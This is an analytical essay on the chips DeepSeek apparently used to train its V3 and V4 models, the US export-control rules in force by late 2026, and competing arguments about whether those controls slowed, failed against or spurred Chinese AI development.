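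The results for DeepSeek's models are as follows. The last column is a rough estimate of how many chips each training run needed, with the full range in brackets:

| Model | Processors per chip | Matching chips | Chips needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 132 | H800, H100 or H200 | 2,000–2,500 |
| V4-Flash | 148 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| V4-Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |

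For V3, the estimate agrees well with the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported. But the estimate can't settle the argument about H100s, because the H800 and H100 have the same number of processors.

The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) describes the physical test, in which a B300 reproduced 445 complete rows of the published weights bit for bit and an H100 did not. An AMD MI300X in an unusual configuration can imitate the Blackwell layouts, so DePue looked for values where the two makers' chips give slightly different results. Of the 377 he found, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 and AMD's in none.

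That test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, and DePue did not repeat the physical test for that model. He considers AMD chips very unlikely, since a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an odd way. The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, so DeepSeek would have used a restricted chip either way.

### What the traces leave open

The starting values show which chips a model began on, but DeepSeek could in principle have trained it on others. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is a mixed case. Moonshot first created most of its parameters on Hopper chips, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. But software normally generates the starting values as the first step of a training run, on the chips that will do the training. Unless DeepSeek had a particular reason to move the model, it probably did at least the early part of V4's training on Blackwell.

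How many chips it used is much less certain. DePue divided the standard estimate of a model's compute by the speed of the chips, assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months. V4-Pro took about 9.7e24 FLOP, and a GB200 peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. For a run of 60 days, this gives

9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (0.35 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2,100 chips.

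A longer run or more use of 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the number. DePue said he was not confident in these figures. They are consistent with The Information's estimate of "several thousand", although the two estimates measure slightly different things.

The weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. A Chinese company can smuggle in Blackwell systems or rent them in data centres abroad. US officials say Moonshot did both, buying some systems and renting time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

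The smuggling story may fit V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. Smugglers reportedly prefer servers with eight B200s, which are small enough to move discreetly, to the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected chips. V4-Flash matches the kind of chip in the smaller servers, while V4-Pro matches the kind that usually comes in the racks. DeepSeek may therefore have trained V4-Pro in a foreign data centre, which would contradict the official's account of Inner Mongolia. This is speculation, since smugglers can move racks too, and their general preference is weak evidence about one customer.

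DePue released code and selected rows of weights for five models, including V3, so that others can repeat the comparisons. Jones reported the findings without reproducing them, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December. DeepSeek does not seem to have replied.

V4 no longer looks like the work of a company that had only weakened or outdated hardware, though its efficiency in FLOPs is the same whichever chips DeepSeek used. The evidence from V3 and R1, which DeepSeek trained on Hopper chips, is unchanged. 2,250 GB200s have about the same peak speed as 5,700 H100s, nearly three times that of the cluster that trained V3.

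### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's legal alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes Ascend, China's leading AI chips. Early in 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei but had done very little with Ascend. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

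Inference is much easier to move to a new chip, and DeepSeek has favoured Huawei for it. Before releasing V4, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to prepare its software, but gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. The head start may not have helped Huawei much. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, said AI coding tools had cut the time needed to adapt software to new hardware from months to weeks.

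In June 2026 a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters. This is harder than adjusting a small part of them. Feng (2026) reported the news in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, based on a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The post listed three research institutes as Huawei's partners, but not DeepSeek. Anyone can download V4-Pro, so the team didn't need DeepSeek's help. The project is evidence that Ascend chips can handle the post-training of a very large model, but not evidence of how DeepSeek made V4. Pre-training is a bigger test, since it takes far more compute and has to run reliably for months.

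Few Chinese developers have attempted that without Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out in January 2024. DePue's survey suggests that the dependence continued into 2026, since the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other companies matched Hopper chips. The delivery company Meituan may be an exception. It says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips other than GPUs, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it.

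DeepSeek now plans to try again. Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. V3's pre-training alone took almost two months, so even if the chips arrive on time, a DeepSeek model trained on them from scratch is unlikely before 2027.

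## What the episode implies for export controls

Opponents and supporters of US chip controls both cite DeepSeek. Some opponents say V3 proved that the controls don't work, and others that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to invent better methods. Supporters reply that better methods make each chip more valuable, and that a shortage hurts a company in ways that one cheap training run doesn't reveal. The rules have also changed several times since DeepSeek trained V3, so evidence about the old rules may not apply to the new ones.

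### The rules in December 2026

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H800 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, set the main limit at a total processing performance of 4,800. That ended sales of the H800, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which rates about 2,400. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang’s Fireside Chat with Wang Jian at the Chain Expo* covered the reversal from the Chinese side.

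In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau used to refuse most applications to export such chips to China, but now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. A company can ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers.

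| Chip | TPP | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Sales stopped in April 2025 and allowed again in July 2025 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Sales ended in October 2023 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | Normally refused |

The January rule applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so a literal reading of that condition and the volume cap leaves little room for new H20 licences.

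Few H200s have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China, which has its own import licences, approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

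Together, 100,000 H200s would have about 3.6 times the peak speed of all the chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had in early 2025. If each ran as fast as the H800s that trained V3, they could repeat its pre-training in 27 hours.

The newest rule concerns renting advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement pause has limits*). But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre that someone else owned. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way. The rule took effect on 19 November,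 and its stated aim is to hinder companies from countries such as China in training advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks chips are more likely to leak to China from those countries. American buyers are exempt from this second requirement.

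Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. V3's cluster had nearly three times as much, but a company could still train V3 under the limit by taking longer. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, pre-training V3 would take about five months on 760 H100s. Pre-training V4-Pro would take about 14 months on 300 GB200s, based on the earlier estimate of its hardware needs. The limit would therefore slow a large training run much more than a small, efficient one. A company could avoid some of the delay by renting from several unconnected data centres.

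### Whether V3 showed that the controls had failed

*Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta and colleagues, had already argued that better software would defeat limits on hardware. The paper added that Chinese companies were getting forbidden chips. It also argued that if the US government lowered its limit on chip performance, Nvidia would design another chip just below the new limit, as it had done with the RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China.

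Gupta and colleagues' main example was Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active parameters. Tencent, which released it in November 2024, said it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues looked for confirmation in the training code, which used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that older Nvidia chips can't handle, and a direct memory connection that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features rule out AMD chips and gaming cards, but an H100 has all of them, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is the company's own statement.

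If the statement is true, Hunyuan-Large is better evidence against the controls than V3, because the H20 was legal even under the stricter 2023 rule. It would also contradict Amodei, who told ChinaTalk that the H20 is not suitable for training. The H20 is slow, but a company can compensate by using more of them. It has about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so at the same utilisation DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s to pre-train V3 in the same time. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which makes its disadvantage look smaller than this.

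But Hunyuan-Large doesn't show that software cancelled the American advantage. Gupta and colleagues compared it with other open models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's V2, but not with the best closed ones. The methods they credited, such as 16-bit arithmetic and Microsoft's software for splitting a model across many chips, were also standard in American laboratories. Methods that everyone uses make training cheaper for everyone, so they don't help a company catch up.

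V3 is even weaker evidence, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rule had mistakenly allowed. Allen's figure for Nvidia's sales implies that Chinese companies could have bought up to 300,000 H800s, at $30,000 each, before the 2023 rule closed the gap. If a chip lasts about four years, companies can use these until 2027. Export controls affect only future purchases, so nobody should have expected the 2023 rule to stop DeepSeek from training V3 in 2024.

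V4 could have tested the stricter rule, since DeepSeek trained it more than two years later. But traces in V4's weights match Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek seems to have obtained better hardware instead of managing without it. This supports Gupta and colleagues' claim that forbidden chips reach Chinese companies, but not their claim about software. The two problems need different remedies. A government can deal with smuggling and renting by inspecting data centres or checking customers, but neither would help if companies no longer needed the chips.

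Gupta and colleagues want the government to define the harmful uses of AI it worries about, create tests for them, and train its own models on weak chips to learn what Chinese companies could do. Sanderson and colleagues also want regulators to follow research on algorithms, because hardware limits can slow progress but not stop it. Both proposals would help a government understand Chinese AI without restraining it, so they could accompany export controls but not replace them.

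### Whether cheaper training makes the controls more important

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from V3. He wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His argument has four premises:

1. Companies spend their efficiency savings on training stronger models.
2. Models keep improving as companies use more compute.
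3. A country's lead in AI therefore depends on how many chips its companies have.
4. Export controls can keep China from getting enough of them.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were meant to stop a company from getting a million chips, not a few tens of thousands, and that some smuggling was to be expected. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase of that size is much harder to hide. By this standard, the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek do not show that the controls failed.

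DeepSeek's later behaviour supports the first two premises. It tripled its pre-training compute for V4 even though its methods had improved, and it blamed V3.2's gaps in knowledge on too little training compute. But the second premise is about the future, and returns could still diminish. Each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last, and many customers may be satisfied with a model that is a few months out of date.

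Amodei's prediction that several companies could make good reasoning models only "temporarily" has not held up well. Nearly two years later, most estimates still put the best Chinese models only a few months behind. Smuggled chips, rented chips and copying from American models may explain part of this. But if companies can evade the controls to that extent, the fourth premise is doubtful.

The small gap also matters because Amodei wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies could spend six months making their systems safe. A pause of that length would use up most or all of the actual lead.

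Amodei's commercial interest in stricter controls is a good reason to check his facts, though it doesn't make him wrong. His remark about the H20 was too strong.

Amodei also had to answer Nvidia's argument that banning American chips creates customers for Huawei. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought that would be too late because he expected the critical period to be 2026 to 2030. As a compromise, the US government now considers allowing sales to China of the H200, which is one generation old, but still refuses to allow sales of Blackwell chips. If Amodei is right about the timing, the government relaxed the rules just as they were becoming most important.

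### Whether the controls caused the innovation

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with few chips were learning to use them more efficiently. Economists call this induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, people look for inventions that use less of it.

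The controls could have had this effect in two ways. They slowed the links between the H800's chips, which gave DeepSeek a reason to reduce communication. They also made chips scarce, which gave it a reason to save compute of every kind. Only the first leaves a clear mark on the engineering:

| Technique | Connection with the H800's slow links | Useful with unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Direct | Sometimes |
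| Sending each token to at most four servers | Weak, since the rules hadn't slowed the network between servers | Yes, if that network is the bottleneck |
| DualPipe | Partial | Yes |
| 8-bit training | None | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | None, and it needs more communication | Yes |
| Multi-head latent attention | None | Yes |

DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, a design that a company worried mainly about slow links would have avoided because it sends so much data between chips. DeepSeek then worked hard to reduce the traffic, and as a result each of its H800s did about as much arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s did for Llama 3.1. This engineering compensated for the slow links but didn't put DeepSeek ahead.

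DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, but kept looking for savings that have nothing to do with the H800. It adopted Muon, a different method of updating the parameters, because models learn faster with it. It also stored the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 8-bit ones.

The effect of chip scarcity is harder to judge, because scarcity would encourage the kind of general savings that DeepSeek made. Liang wanted to build stronger models with limited resources, but DeepSeek's resources would have been limited even without the controls. Companies with plenty of chips, such as Google, also look for savings. The controls also can't explain why DeepSeek stood out in China, since its Chinese rivals faced the same rules and most of them were still copying Llama's design in early 2024.

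Even if the controls caused some of the innovation, DeepSeek may have lost more from them than it gained. Suppose DeepSeek would have had three times as many chips without the controls. The controls would then have helped it only if they made its methods more than three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. In DeepSeek's own tests, the mixture of experts, its largest single saving in training, made training about three times as efficient, and the basic idea came from elsewhere. With fewer chips, DeepSeek could also run fewer experiments, which makes better methods harder to find.

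The controls could still have helped China as a whole. DeepSeek published its methods, so its chip shortage may have led to savings in compute for other Chinese companies too. But American companies can read the same papers, and they have more chips to use the methods on.

### Where a shortage of chips hurts most

A shortage of chips could hold a company back in experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users even if every final training run goes smoothly.

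The best-known evidence that export controls hindered DeepSeek is Liang's complaint that its problem was chip bans, not money. He was speaking to a Chinese publication and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. But DeepSeek has since turned to outside investors, so money seems to have become more important.

Liang's estimate that Chinese work needed four times as much compute describes the efficiency of Chinese methods and data, although some people read it as a measure of the chip shortage. The shortage compounds the inefficiency, so a company with a tenth of its rival's chips and a quarter of its rival's efficiency has a fortieth of the rival's effective compute. DeepSeek's researchers could try to narrow the efficiency gap themselves, but they could narrow the chip gap only by buying or renting more chips.

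Reinforcement learning has probably increased the need for chips. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, coding, following instructions and other areas, each with its own round of reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. The models have to write enormous numbers of answers during this training, and DeepSeek has not published how much compute it took.

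Amodei wanted to ban the H20 because it is good at generating text. He thought DeepSeek might have used H20s for part of R1's training. A rule based only on arithmetic speed misses the H20's strength in text generation. The January 2026 rule partly corrects this by also limiting memory bandwidth, but the limit is high enough to allow both the H20 and the H200.

Some evidence suggests that pre-training is the harder problem for Chinese companies. The Chinese investment analysts Dolphin Research report in *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (Huxiu, 2026) that leading companies still pre-train on foreign chips and use domestic ones mainly for post-training. They estimate that Moonshot AI does about 70% of its frontier pre-training on Blackwell chips rented abroad, and most of the rest on Nvidia chips in China. They consider domestic chips good enough for serving users but unproven for training the most advanced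 models.

Even if Huawei's chips are good enough, they are in short supply. DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy at least 160,000 of Huawei's next chips, which Dolphin Research estimates is about 40% of a year's production. Dolphin expects this to make it harder for smaller companies to get the chips they need to serve their users. US controls contribute to the shortage because they also cover the equipment China needs to make chips.

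DeepSeek's prices may also be a sign that it is short of chips. It charges less at quiet times of day, as little as 0.02 yuan per million tokens for text it has already processed. These discounts move demand away from the busiest hours, which helps a company that is short of chips, but they would also make sense for a company with plenty, since idle chips earn nothing. Dolphin Research also found that an October update to V4.1-Flash cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3, partly because the model wrote shorter answers and repeated fewer steps. That saving lets DeepSeek serve more users with the same hardware, so better algorithms help with this shortage too.

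### What would have happened without the controls

All of these arguments depend on what would have happened if the United States had never restricted chips. Nobody knows how many chips DeepSeek would have bought, or whether it would have worked as hard on efficiency. ByteDance or Alibaba, which have far more money, might have bought so many that DeepSeek never stood out. DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded, and a Chinese company that gave up on a large model in 2023 for lack of chips would not have published a technical report on it.

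A better test would compare Chinese laboratories with similar ones elsewhere that could buy any chip they could afford, such as Mistral in France:

effect of the controls = change at Chinese laboratories − change at comparable laboratories.

The effect of export controls could be estimated by taking the change at companies subject to them and subtracting the change at companies that weren't. The change could be in training compute, efficiency or the lag behind the best models. The subtraction removes progress that everyone shared, such as the general fall in training costs. However, only a handful of companies are suitable, and DeepSeek has no record from before the controls because High-Flyer founded it seven months after the first ones. Methods and models also spread between countries, so the two groups aren't independent.

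Comparisons between Chinese companies may be more useful. ByteDance and Tencent now have permission to receive H200s, and other companies may not get as many. If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese AI back, these two should gain on their Chinese rivals over the next year or so. But both are unusually rich, so they might gain anyway.

The November rule provides another opportunity to test the effect of limiting compute. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If the government enforces the rule and refuses most applications, companies that depend on foreign data centres should fall behind those with enough chips at home. Moonshot would be the obvious company to watch.

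Researchers would also have to account for American companies' efforts to prevent copying. Dolphin Research reports that some people in the Chinese industry blame these efforts, including the hiding of models' reasoning, for recently widening the gap from about three months to between six and twelve. If Moonshot's next model is further behind, the cause may be that the company lost access to Blackwell chips or that it can no longer learn as much from American models. Knowing how much compute was used to train the model would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the loss of chips should reduce that amount.
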